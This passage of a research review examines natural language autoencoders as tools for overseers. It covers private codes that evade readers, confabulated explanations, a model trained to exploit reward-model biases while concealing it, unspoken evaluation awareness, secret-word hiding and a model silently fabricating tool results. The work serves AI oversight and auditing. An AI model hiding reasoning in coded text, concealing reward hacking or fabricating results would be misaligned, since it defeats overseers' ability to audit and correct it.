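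The precautions did not prevent this, and the researchers' check for trivial protocols did not detect it. The check measured how varied the selected words were, since a simple code would reuse a few of them. When the film-review explainer could always see the classifier's answer, its selections were only about as varied as if it had drawn evenly on 13 words, and the layperson was right 99.9% of the time. At the 20% setting the equivalent was about 66 words, far below the hundreds for other explainers. On sentence pairs, variety at the 20% setting was normal, so the check flagged the film-review explanations, which people understood, but missed the sentence-pair explanations, which they didn't.

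The explainer's access to the classifier's answers may explain what went wrong. On sentence pairs, the layperson matched the classifier 81% of the time when the explainer never saw those answers, and 93% when it saw a fifth of them. The gain apparently came from the explainer knowing the answer, as with the leaked answers in simulatability tests.

### An agent that writes to its earlier self

Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, make the explainer its own reader. Their agent, developed at DeepMind, moves through a simulated building with a duck in each of four outer rooms. Every duck has a made-up tag, such as "dax" or "plork", and the agent earns a reward for reaching the duck with the requested tag. The tags usually stay where they are between trials, so remembering their locations helps the agent. The agent's explanation is a message about which room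 it believes each tag is in.

A decoder trained to read such a message out of the agent's memory may report information that has no effect on what the agent does. Feeding the message back into the agent barely helps, because the speaker (the decoder) and the listener (the agent) have the same information. The agent can already use what is in its memory, so it never needs to learn to use the message.

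*Causal self-talk* creates a difference between speaker and listener by resetting the agent's memory during training to its state at the start of the episode, while keeping the latest message. The agent then has to use the message to decide how to act. In one version, it learns from the rewards it earns after the reset. In a second, it learns to reproduce the actions it would have taken with its memory intact, and in a third, to reproduce the memory itself.

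Roy and colleagues test such messages in two ways. The weaker test checks whether the agent goes where its own message suggests. In the stronger test, which they call *causal faithfulness*, they insert a message that places the tag in a random room and check whether the agent goes there. Ordinary decoders passed the weaker test but did no better than chance on the stronger one, and feeding their messages back in raised the result only slightly. All three versions of self-talk did much better when the message was a set of coded values. When it was a sentence, training on rewards worked best, while training to reproduce the memory either disrupted the agent's learning or had little effect.

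The messages stayed readable because the simulator supplied the correct location of every tag, and the agent learned to state it. Few explanations can be trained against known correct answers like this. The stronger test resets the agent's memory before inserting the message, so it shows that the agent can follow its messages, but not that it relies on them when its memory is intact.

### Training a natural language autoencoder

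No answer key exists for what a large language model is privately representing. Natural language autoencoders do without one by rewarding descriptions from which another model can rebuild an activation. This resembles the least successful version of self-talk, but an NLA leaves the model under study unchanged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one as follows:

1. They run text through the target model and record its activation at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through. They scale every activation to the same length.
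2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with a placeholder in it, and the activation takes the placeholder's position as though it were a word. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages about it.
3. The reconstructor reads only those passages. It is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer the activation came from, with a final step that turns its own internal state into the rebuilt activation.
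4. The researchers compare the two activations and update both models.

If *h* is the original activation, *z* the description and R(*z*) the rebuilt activation, the loss is

average of ‖*h* − R(*z*)‖²,

which is the squared distance between the two lists of numbers. The reconstruction score compares this with the loss from ignoring the description and always guessing the average activation *h̄*:

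score = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − R(*z*)‖²) ÷ (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²).

For example, if always guessing the average gives a loss of 0.50 and the NLA's loss is 0.15, the score is 0.7. A perfect copy scores 1.

The reconstructor outputs a list of numbers, so ordinary training can correct each one directly. Because the verbalizer outputs text, it is trained by reinforcement learning instead. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with the lowest reconstruction error more likely. No gradient passes from the reconstructor back into the verbalizer, and within each step the verbalizer is trained as if the reconstructor were fixed. But both models change at every step, so the reconstructor gradually adapts to the verbalizer's way of writing.

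Plain copies of the target model are a poor starting point because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word and produces nonsense. The researchers begin with a *warm start*. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize the four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. The reconstruction score after this stage is typically between 0.3 and 0.4.

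Opus 4.5 sees the texts but never the activations, so its summaries are informed guesses about what a model might be representing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The summaries' style of short paragraphs with bold headings also persists through later training. A description may therefore read like a sensible account of a model's thinking because of the warm start, so an overseer shouldn't count its tone as evidence that it is accurate.

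During the reinforcement learning, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving too far from its warm start. The penalty is proportional to

average of log [ V(*z* | *h*) / V₀(*z* | *h*) ],

where V is the probability that the current verbalizer gives to a description and V₀ is the probability that it gave at the beginning. The average is over descriptions that the current verbalizer writes. Unlike Sullivan and Koller's measure of drift, this penalty registers even occasional nonsense, because the starting model would have found it extremely improbable. A fluent falsehood costs much less, since the starting model might easily have written it too.

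The finished NLAs in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the score by about the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. kitft's model card *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* gives a score of 0.752 for an NLA that anyone can download, and recommends using its two halves as a pair. The score is also measured with the two halves paired, and *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) distinguishes it from the score under an independent reconstructor.

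### Garbled text and hidden codes

In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction score went up. Lewis's game allows this outcome, and small networks had often reached it. Here it occurred in language models that could write good English. But these verbalizers had not yet learned to write English about activations, so the runs don't show that training would turn readable descriptions into garbled ones.

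Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the later NLAs for hidden codes, or *steganography*, by rewriting the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Rewriting would destroy any information hidden in the verbalizer's exact choice or order of words. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. The researchers found little evidence of hidden coding, but they think enough optimization pressure would likely produce it eventually.

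This is good evidence against codes that depend on particular words, but weaker evidence against a shift in meaning that a paraphrase would preserve. For example, if the verbalizer had come to use "a legal document" for any formal text, the reconstructor might still recover the right activation from a paraphrase such as "a contract or court filing", and a human might still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

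Two other rewrites lowered the score substantially. One compressed each description into two or three sentences, and the other removed claims that contradicted each other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected both drops, since both rewrites delete content, and don't regard them as clear signs of a code. But the second drop suggests that the reconstructor benefits from contradictory claims that a careful human reader would discard. The gap may also have grown late in training, and the quality of the writing declined steadily.

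The explainer could also earn a high score by copying out the text that produced the activation. Its descriptions do sometimes quote that text word for word, but they are under 500 tokens long and the training texts were longer, so a complete copy wouldn't fit.

### Editing a description to change the model

If the words in a description have their usual meaning, changing a word should change the activation to match. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the descriptions suggested that it planned to end the second with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the descriptions. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the rebuilt activations to the model's own activation at the end of the first line. When the addition was strong enough, the "rabbit"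 endings disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. The edit succeeded about half the time, and some of the other completions were odd, such as "a mouse in a house of a cat".

Adding anything related to mice might make a model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. The researchers then edited the descriptions to say that even numbers brought a penalty. The resulting change made odd answers more common than a random change did, even though neither "reward" nor "penalty" names a number. The behavior itself was fragile and did not appear through Anthropic's public interface.

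These experiments show that "mouse" and "penalty" have close to their ordinary meanings for the reconstructor, which is evidence against a private code for those words. They are weaker evidence that the original descriptions were accurate, because a reconstructor that uses ordinary English meanings could also turn an invented description into an effective edit.

The study's best confirmation came from evidence outside the NLA. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions had referred to Russian well before the reply began, even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. We don't know how many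 other leads from NLAs failed, but a false lead here would only have meant an unsuccessful search.

### Measuring unspoken suspicion

In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 appeared to suspect it was being tested without saying so. To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the descriptions of 50 random positions in each response for signs that Opus 4.6 thought it was being evaluated. They counted a response if at least one description showed such signs. The checking model agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

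Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16% of responses in a test of destructive coding, where the model never voiced suspicion. The figure was 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% in real conversations on claude.ai. The measured rate was above 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. In a separate sample of 50 coding sessions at Anthropic, two counted as suspicious, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

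As expected, the rate also rose in all six evaluations the researchers tried when they pushed the model's internal state toward a representation of being tested, and it fell when they pushed the other way. The prompts stayed the same, so the verbalizer must have been responding to something in the activations. But this doesn't settle whether the unaltered model suspected it was being tested. A typical benchmark question has a recognizable format, and an activation might represent that format without the model concluding that it is under evaluation. The verbalizer is a full language model and could draw that conclusion itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list this ability to infer more than the activation contains as one of the method's limitations.

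The percentages also depend on how many positions the researchers sample. If one description in a thousand contained a false alarm, about 5% of responses with 50 descriptions each would count as suspicious. In the blackmail test, by contrast, the method found less suspicion than the model expressed openly. The 50 positions often missed the short passage in which the model voiced its suspicion, and even descriptions from positions right next to that passage did not mention a test. The researchers therefore recommend using the rates only to compare conditions.

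### Finding a hidden motive

A more practical test is whether an auditor does better with an NLA than without one. Anthropic researchers had earlier trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a made-up Oxford study, which claimed that the reward models used in training share 52 biases, such as a liking for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned this model and examined it with various tools. The agent succeeded if it worked out that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models.

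Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the model's training data. Agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for inspecting the model's internals. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions and found the addition labeled as a known bias of reward models.

The improvement is large in relative terms, but the agents still failed more than five times out of six. The NLA did not help them find significantly more of the odd habits. It also gave no advantage when they could search the documents from the model's first stage of training, because searching for "reward model" turned up the made-up study almost immediately. The choice of layer also mattered, since NLAs for a later layer described individual biases but didn't connect them with reward models.

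The wins are also harder to interpret because the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under audit, so it had the made-up study in its own weights. Its descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study even when the prompt was a general question such as "What is your hidden goal?" The verbalizer may have decoded the study from the activation, or the activation may only have triggered what was already in the verbalizer's weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see the result as NLA training bringing out the model's hidden knowledge, which fits either account. Both kinds of description can give an auditor a lead, but only a description decoded from the activation reports what the model was representing at that moment.

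### Which claims are false?

The descriptions contain many claims about the text the model was reading, which a reader can check against that text. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted such claims from the descriptions produced by Opus 4.6's NLA and judged a substantial share of them false. In a related measurement, the share of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, so the reconstruction score improved without the descriptions becoming more accurate.

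The verbalizer's claims about the theme of a text were true more often than its claims about details. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records correctly gave the subject but named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighboring positions were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore advise reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur. This seems a sensible rule of thumb, but neighboring activations are often similar, so the verbalizer could repeat the same mistake about all of them.

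They also removed claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims did more damage than removing false ones, so the training reward favors truth to some extent. But removing false claims related to the text did more damage than removing unrelated false ones. A wrong name from the right period of Korean history apparently helps the reconstructor get closer to the activation, so training would tend to keep it. Results varied a lot around these averages, and the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim. These findings give some experimental support to Šekrst and Geld's distinction between identifying an activation and describing it truthfully.

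These patterns all concern claims about the text. They may not carry over to claims about the model's reasoning, which is what an overseer mostly wants to know about, because nobody can look up the answer there.

### When more training makes descriptions less useful

NLAs are now a regular tool in Anthropic's audits. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that researchers used them during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither its prompt nor its output mentioned. The study also used Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, to test how the length of training affects NLAs' descriptions.

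Every measure of usefulness rose during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, the descriptions kept getting better at revealing a secret word that the model had learned to conceal. But they got worse at indicating when the author of a passage had lived, and at naming a method the model might have used to solve a mathematics problem without writing out the steps, such as "using Vieta's formula", even though the reconstruction reward continued to rise.

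Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer uses the space in a description for whatever most helps rebuild the activation, and that this can crowd out information an auditor would want. If so, its descriptions became more useful to its training listener and less useful to the overseer, while remaining ordinary English. A test for garbled or hidden codes would miss this problem.

They also tested whether descriptions reveal things the model can't report when asked. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B was better at identifying an essay writer's native language from a few descriptions than from the essay itself. It was also better at placing a book excerpt in its historical period and estimating a blogger's age. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so an overseer with access to a stronger model might not need the descriptions for such questions.

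To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing added a judge in the last 50 steps of training. The judge, a language model that could see the original text, rewarded verifiably true claims and penalized verifiably false ones. The descriptions became much more accurate and most other measures held steady, though the NLA became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added to the model's activations.

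When they used the judge throughout training instead, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged, much like the "be safe" rules in Pres and colleagues' experiments. Vague claims are hard to prove wrong. The judge could also check only what the text revealed, so it couldn't penalize false claims about the model's reasoning. A verbalizer could therefore learn to be careful about the text and remain just as unreliable about the model.

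## Can an overseer rely on explanations written for another model?

An NLA's verbalizer learns to write for its reconstructor, but it is the overseer who has to act on the text. Suppose a model picked answer D on a biology question only because the prompt said that a professor favored D. An overseer reads a description of one of the model's activations to find out why it picked D. The description could fail her in three ways:

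- **Private code.** The description says that the model is recalling a textbook, and the reconstructor has learned to treat that phrase as a sign that the model is following a hint. The fact is in the text, but only the reconstructor can get it out.
- **Confabulation.** The description says that the model is recalling a textbook, and the verbalizer simply made this up. The phrase tells the reconstructor nothing about the hint either.
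- **Missing detail.** The description says, correctly, that the model is answering a biology question, and leaves out the hint.

An explanation written in a private code can look identical to a confabulated one, but an overseer with a dictionary for the code could recover the truth only from the coded explanation. An omitted detail is harder to notice because nothing in the text is wrong.

### What relabeling does to the score

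Denamganaï's proof that a reconstruction score can't rule out a private code starts with any NLA and builds a second one from it. Let σ be a rule that exchanges texts one for one, so that no two texts turn into the same text. The new verbalizer takes what the old verbalizer V would have written and applies σ. The new reconstructor undoes σ and then does what the old reconstructor R would have done. In symbols, where ∘ means "applied after" and σ⁻¹ undoes σ,

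(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V.

The two exchanges cancel out, so every activation leads to the same rebuilt activation as before.

For example, suppose each description contains two claims, one about the topic and one about the model's plan, and σ swaps "refuse" and "comply" but leaves the topic unchanged. When a user asks about trademarks and the model is going to refuse, the old verbalizer writes "a trademark question; the model plans to refuse", and the new one writes "a trademark question; the model plans to comply". The new reconstructor changes "comply" back to "refuse" and rebuilds the same activation, so the score stays the same. If an overseer could always tell the plan from the old descriptions, the new ones will mislead her every time. Checking the topic against the conversation won't reveal the error, because the topic is still correct.

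Reading relabeled text at face value has the same effect as reading the original text with the wrong dictionary. How much a reader learns therefore depends on whether her dictionary matches the verbalizer's, and the score contains no information about her dictionary.

These results limit what a score can guarantee, but they don't show what training will produce. The usual warm start on English summaries makes a complete swap of "refuse" and "comply" unlikely, and Denamganaï accepts that high scores and readable descriptions might occur together in the NLAs people actually train.

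An experiment that Denamganaï cites suggests that an NLA's score is only loosely related to how plausible its claims are. It compared two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, that differed only in the example descriptions used for the warm start. The first learned from the usual summaries and the second from deliberately false ones. After reinforcement learning, the first scored 0.70 and the second 0.68. The share of the first NLA's claims that a model judge found plausible fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning, while the second's rose only from 0.08% to 0.7%.

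A developer could hardly tell from scores of 0.70 and 0.68 which NLA had learned from falsehoods, although neither NLA is a relabeling of the other and a model's judgments of plausibility are a rough measure. The scores also don't show how the false descriptions worked. The descriptions might have been a code, or a few true words among them might have accounted for most of their effect.

### Private codes in a made-up world

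Distinguishing a code from a confabulation requires knowing the truth about each activation. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Hiskias Dingeto made this possible by training small language models from scratch on 120,000 stories made from a template. In each story, a named character is in some place with some object, then does an activity and finds something. Dingeto recorded the activation after the story had given the name, place and object, but before the activity and the ending. An NLA then described the activation in a sentence of the same form.

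The *claim-flipping audit* works on one claim at a time:

1. Rebuild the activation from the description and note the score.
2. Replace one claim with a false alternative, or with a different one if it was already false, and leave the rest alone.
3. Rebuild the activation again. If the score drops by more than a set threshold, the reconstruction depends on that claim, and Dingeto calls the claim *grounded*.
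4. Check whether the original claim was true.

If a false claim is grounded, the wrong word is helping the reconstructor, which is the sign of a private code; an ungrounded false claim looks like a confabulation.

In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The description placed her at a market with a mirror but still scored 0.94, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Flipping "market" lowered the score by 0.10 and flipping "mirror" lowered it by 0.11, while flipping the name, which was correct, lowered it by only 0.01. The description also said that Mia went on to paint. The story hadn't reached her activity when Dingeto recorded the activation, so the verbalizer had no access to it, yet flipping "paint" lowered the score by 0.14. That part of the sentence apparently carried some other information from the verbalizer to the reconstructor.

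Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training, even though the verbalizers started from correct descriptions. In the affected parts of the sentence, the share of grounded claims was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share of true claims.

Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen this verbalizer's output, and the share of grounded claims in those parts fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so a weaker reconstructor doesn't explain the drop. A new reconstructor trained on differently phrased sentences gave much the same result.

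The codes are better evidence than the garbled text in Anthropic's early runs, because they arose in fluent sentences after a proper warm start. But the setting probably encouraged them. Each part of the sentence had only 6 to 20 possible words, and the verbalizer filled in every part even when the activation contained nothing about it, which left the words in those parts free for other uses.

### How a released NLA earns its score

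The audit's results were different for a publicly available NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto flipped 1,517 specific claims in the NLA's descriptions of web text and found that only about 2% were grounded, although the descriptions scored 0.84 on the same scale. The grounded share was 4.2% at the most lenient threshold and 1.6% at the strictest.

The audit misses a lot, so 2% is a lower bound. In a related check, reconstruction scores picked out a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the audit missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share would be nearer 8%, but the two procedures differ so much that this is only a rough guess. Poor edits can also inflate the figure. Dingeto tried another judge model, and about a third of its edits were invalid, mostly because they changed the surrounding text as well as the claim. This made grounding look about seven times as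 common.

If single claims hardly matter, the score must come from something else. Dingeto altered whole descriptions to find out what:

| Change to the description | Share of the score that remained |
| --- | --- |
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Blank out function words, such as "the" | 85% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Blank out content words | 4% |

The reconstructor evidently relies on the gist of the description. Like Anthropic's own paraphrase tests, this is evidence against a code that depends on exact wording.

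The details may not have been available to the verbalizer. Simple probes fitted to the same activations recovered specific facts only about 6% of the time after correcting for chance, compared with 18% for gist. Much of the confabulation may therefore come from the verbalizer filling in missing details because its format calls for specifics. Sampling more descriptions helps only a little. When a judge chose the most truthful of five, the share of false claims fell from 75% to 69%.

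Audrey Anurin, whose work Denamganaï summarizes, also found that released NLAs mostly summarize the preceding text and often make up quotations from it. Another model's reconstructor could still use their descriptions, but the score fell by 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. So partners fit their language to each other to some extent, even when most of it is plain summary.

### The right conversation and the wrong details

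A more direct test for an overseer, who doesn't rebuild activations, is whether a description helps its reader recognize a true statement. Denamganaï tested this with the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, using 96 and 93 real chatbot conversations respectively. A language model wrote short true accounts of each conversation, covering its topic, its genre and what the user and the assistant did. It then made up to eight altered versions of each account by changing one or two claims, such as turning a "reality-shifting adventure" into a "time-traveling adventure". The reader got the NLA's description of one activation near the end of the conversation and had to pick or rank the accounts.

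In the *identification* test, the wrong answers were true accounts of other conversations. In the *discrimination* test, they were the edited rivals. The score is the share of wrong answers that the reader ranks below the true account, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

A reader can beat 0.5 in the discrimination test without any help from the description, because an edited account may sound slightly unnatural. To measure this effect, Denamganaï kept the accounts the same but gave the reader the description of a different conversation. The resulting score is the *shuffled-evidence floor*. For a model judge reading Qwen's descriptions, the floor was 0.563 and the score with the right description was 0.615. The gain over the floor is

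(0.615 − 0.563) ÷ (1 − 0.563) = 12%.

The right description closed 12% of the gap between the score possible from the accounts alone and a perfect score. The calculation has the same form as the normalized gain in simulatability tests.

The gains for Qwen were:

| Reader and what it read | Identification | Discrimination | Discrimination, true account reworded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model judge, the conversation itself | 95% | 100% | 92% |
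| Model judge, the description | 73% | 12% | 13% |
| Qwen's own reconstructor, the description | 58% | 18% | 2% |
| Linear probe, the activation | 74% | 17% | 5% |

As a reader, the reconstructor turned the description and each account into activations and compared them. Its gain nearly vanished when the true account was worded differently, so it had probably been responding to the wording. For Gemma, the judge's gain from the descriptions was about 25% with either wording.

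So readers could learn a good deal from the descriptions about which conversation was involved, but little about which details were true. An earlier experiment by Sviatoslav Chalnev, which Denamganaï cites, similarly found that descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this to show that the two halves were working together, not that the descriptions were good.

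Private conventions don't explain the poor discrimination. Gemma's reconstructor gained about as much from Qwen's descriptions as Qwen's own reconstructor did. It gained 12 points more than Qwen's reconstructor from Gemma's descriptions, which suggests that Gemma and its reconstructor did share conventions an outsider misses. But its gain was still only about 22%, so even a reader who knew every convention would have done badly. The difference also reversed when the true accounts were reworded, and Denamganaï couldn't explain why.

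Denamganaï had predicted this result, because the training objective never rewards a description for ruling out a false account. That may be part of the reason, but methods with other objectives did no better. Answers from an *Activation Oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about activations, gave the judge a gain of 19% on Gemma. This was not a test of the Oracle's best use, because it got only the generic request "Describe this text." and read a layer it wasn't trained on. The *logit lens*, which lists the words an activation would make most likely if it came from the last layer, gave a gain of at most 7%.

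The probe's low score suggests a simpler reason. One activation near the end of a long conversation may not hold many of the conversation's details in an accessible form. An overseer also doesn't need an NLA to find out what a conversation said, since they can read it. The test's design accounts for part of the gap between the descriptions and the conversation, because a model reading the conversation had already removed rivals that it couldn't reject. No people took part, so we don't know how a human overseer would compare with the judge. Even so, success on these claims, which anyone could check against the conversation, would have been a reason to trust the descriptions on claims that can't be checked.

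### Did the hint cause the answer?

Denamganaï also tested readers on whether a hint caused a model's answer, which the transcript alone doesn't settle. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. When the prompt adds that a Stanford professor favors D, the model switches to D, so the hint caused that answer. When the professor favors B instead, the model keeps B, so the hint made no difference. In both transcripts, the hint names a letter and the model answers with that letter. Only the run without a hint distinguishes the two cases, but no reader saw it.

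The reader had to choose between an account saying that the hint drove the answer and one saying that the model relied on its own knowledge. The hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, so on one of the two question sets, a reader who knew the correct answers could score 0.82 without learning anything about the model. Denamganaï therefore also scored the readers on only the prompts where every hint was wrong.

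No reader of the NLA's descriptions gained more than 8% on any version of the test, for either model. None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the moment of answering. A linear probe trained to tell the two cases apart scored 0.73 and 0.72 on Qwen's activations for the two question sets, and 0.87 and 0.76 on Gemma's, so the activations contained information that the descriptions left out. Denamganaï had chosen the position where the probe did best on Qwen, which somewhat favors the probe's scores. At the end of the hint, Qwen's descriptions echoed its content whether or not the hint changed the answer.

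Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B. The model saw 30 questions with a black square marking the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. A judge read a description of the activation at the last square and decided whether the mark had influenced the model's wrong answer. The result improved early on, as did all their other measures, but neither longer training nor changes to the NLA improved it further. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations contain little information about what a model would have done under other circumstances. The probe results make that doubtful for hints in Denamganaï's set-up, but the models and tasks differ, so both could be right.

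An overseer with labeled examples could train her own probe, but she would have to know what to look for, whereas an NLA is supposed to find things that nobody thought to ask about. Šekrst and Geld warn that a regulator who has heard that NLAs reveal a model's true thoughts may conclude that a model is innocent if no description incriminates it. An overseer who reasoned this way from these descriptions would have cleared every model that followed a hint.

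### Secrets that do reach the text

Other tests have gone much better for NLAs. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) generated 4.7 million descriptions, covering every position in transcripts from four open models. Some of the transcripts came from versions of these models that had learned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. The verbalizers had been trained only on the original models.

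For each original model, the three versions received identical prompts that contained none of the secret words. The descriptions included a version's own word at 12% to 25% of the positions in these prompts, and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. The verbalizer can't have got the word by summarizing the prompt, because the same prompt led to three different words. The word also appeared in readable text, so the pair wasn't using a private code for it.

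Torrielli and colleagues also studied prompt injections, in which someone plants an instruction in a text that a model is processing. Descriptions of positions inside the planted instruction were 13 to 66 times as likely to be about the threat as descriptions of positions outside it. This is closer to identification than discrimination, since the judge checked only whether a description was about the threat, not whether its details were right. That was a problem in a dataset of attempts to steal an access code, where the system prompt told the model to protect the code, so descriptions counted as being about the threat even when nobody was attacking.

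The choice of position made a large difference. On three of the four datasets, reading just the 5% of positions selected by their place in the chat format was about 96% as successful as reading all of them. Denamganaï read one position per transcript, so some of the missing details might have appeared at other positions. They might also be in another layer. Bazzani and Mossing found that an NLA revealed six secret words more reliably when they gave it an activation from an earlier layer than the one it was trained on. An NLA that received 28 layers at once also did better on these words.

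There is also direct evidence that verbalizers use words in their ordinary senses. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted activations, for example taking "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and checked whether the description mentioned the expected word, here "queen". At the most informative position, the descriptions named the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never named the subtracted one, which would not happen if the verbalizer's vocabulary were scrambled.

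Blasi Núñez and colleagues then subtracted an original model's activation from those of versions trained to keep a word secret. Descriptions of the differences revealed the word for most versions. A harder task was to detect models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training on things like bad medical advice. NLAs did better on this task than a method that used only the models' outputs, but worse than the best existing techniques.

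These successes are compatible with the failure on hints. Training a model to keep hinting at "moon" probably makes that one concept prominent in many of its activations, and English has a word for it. It is harder to describe in a short summary of an activation whether a hint changed an answer, because that depends on how what the model did compares with what it would have done without the hint.

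A description can also contain both useful and false claims. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks with a broken tool and selected cases in which the model made up a result without saying so. Some descriptions of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". In tests by Camila Blank and colleagues, which Denamganaï reports, the model had to work out an unstated step, such as that element 26 is iron before giving the symbol Fe. NLAs often revealed the step, but nearly every description also made a claim that the surrounding text contradicted. An overseer can use such descriptions as leads if she has another way to check them.

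### Training the model so that others can check it

Dingeto proposes a check that doesn't depend on the description at all. The method, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), changes the model under study instead of the verbalizer. While the model is learning to predict text, small linear predictors read its activations and try to recover facts that the developer has chosen. Training minimizes

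language-modeling loss + *w* × the predictors' loss,

where *w* sets how much the chosen facts matter. This pushes the model to keep those facts in a form that a simple probe can read. To make sure that the model and the predictors haven't developed a code of their own, Dingeto evaluates the result with new probes.

In the story world, NLAs trained on RECAP models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared in any of the five runs. The description of Mia's story now placed her in the forest with the compass, and flipping either word lowered the score by about a third. The description still included an invented ending, in which she found an acorn, but that word had no effect on the reconstruction.

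The improvement was only partial on Pythia-160M, a small model already trained on ordinary text. The chosen facts were whether each of 64 words had appeared in the recent context. With RECAP, 44% to 46% of the words that the verbalizer stated had actually appeared, compared with 6% without it. A new probe was much more reliable than the text. It scored a true claim from the verbalizer above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. The model was slightly worse at predicting text with RECAP, but Dingeto couldn't distinguish the difference from zero.

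Dingeto also tested the probe against deliberate deception by replacing true words in the descriptions with whichever false words best preserved the reconstruction score. This avoided about 87% of the penalty for a random false word, so the score was nearly useless for detecting lies. The probe still ranked true words above the false ones 95% of the time with RECAP, but only 51% of the time without it.

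RECAP protects only the chosen facts. For words outside the set of 64, the probe did no better with RECAP than without it. Most of the benefit was also gone after 250 steps of further training without the predictors. Even when a probe can read a fact, that fact may play no part in the model's behavior. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's behavior barely changed.

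RECAP also needs correct labels for the facts during training. These labels are easy to get when the facts are words in a text, but then an overseer could read the text instead. A developer might get labels for the influence of hints by running each question with and without a hint, as Denamganaï did. Nobody has a comparable source of labels for a model's plans or its suspicion that it is being tested.

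## Which training methods keep explanations readable to outsiders?

RECAP changes what the model under study represents, while most other proposals change how a speaker learns to write. Some of these keep the speaker's language close to English or vary its listeners. Others rule out arbitrary signals or reward text that a weaker reader can check.

### Paying for fluent English

The most direct remedy for drift is to reward the speaker for writing ordinary English. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) tested this in a translation game. One network translates a French picture caption into English, and a second translates that English into German. Both start with ordinary translation training, but the game itself scores only the German. Each caption also has a human-written English version, so the researchers could measure how far the first network's English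 drifted from it.

The speaker's full reward has three terms:

log p(German | message) + β × log p(message) + γ × log p(picture | message)

The first term is high when the message leads the second network to the correct German. The second comes from a language model and is high for fluent English. The third comes from a model that matches sentences to pictures. β and γ weight the last two terms. The scores below are in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

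| Training | English messages | German translations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the game | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second network learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn, German reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| The same, with the fluency reward | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| The same, with fluency and picture rewards | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Without the extra rewards, the English score fell by more than half while the German improved. One speaker came to write "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 test captions whose English version mentions a child, although nothing in its training data linked the two words. The second network still produced the German word for "child".

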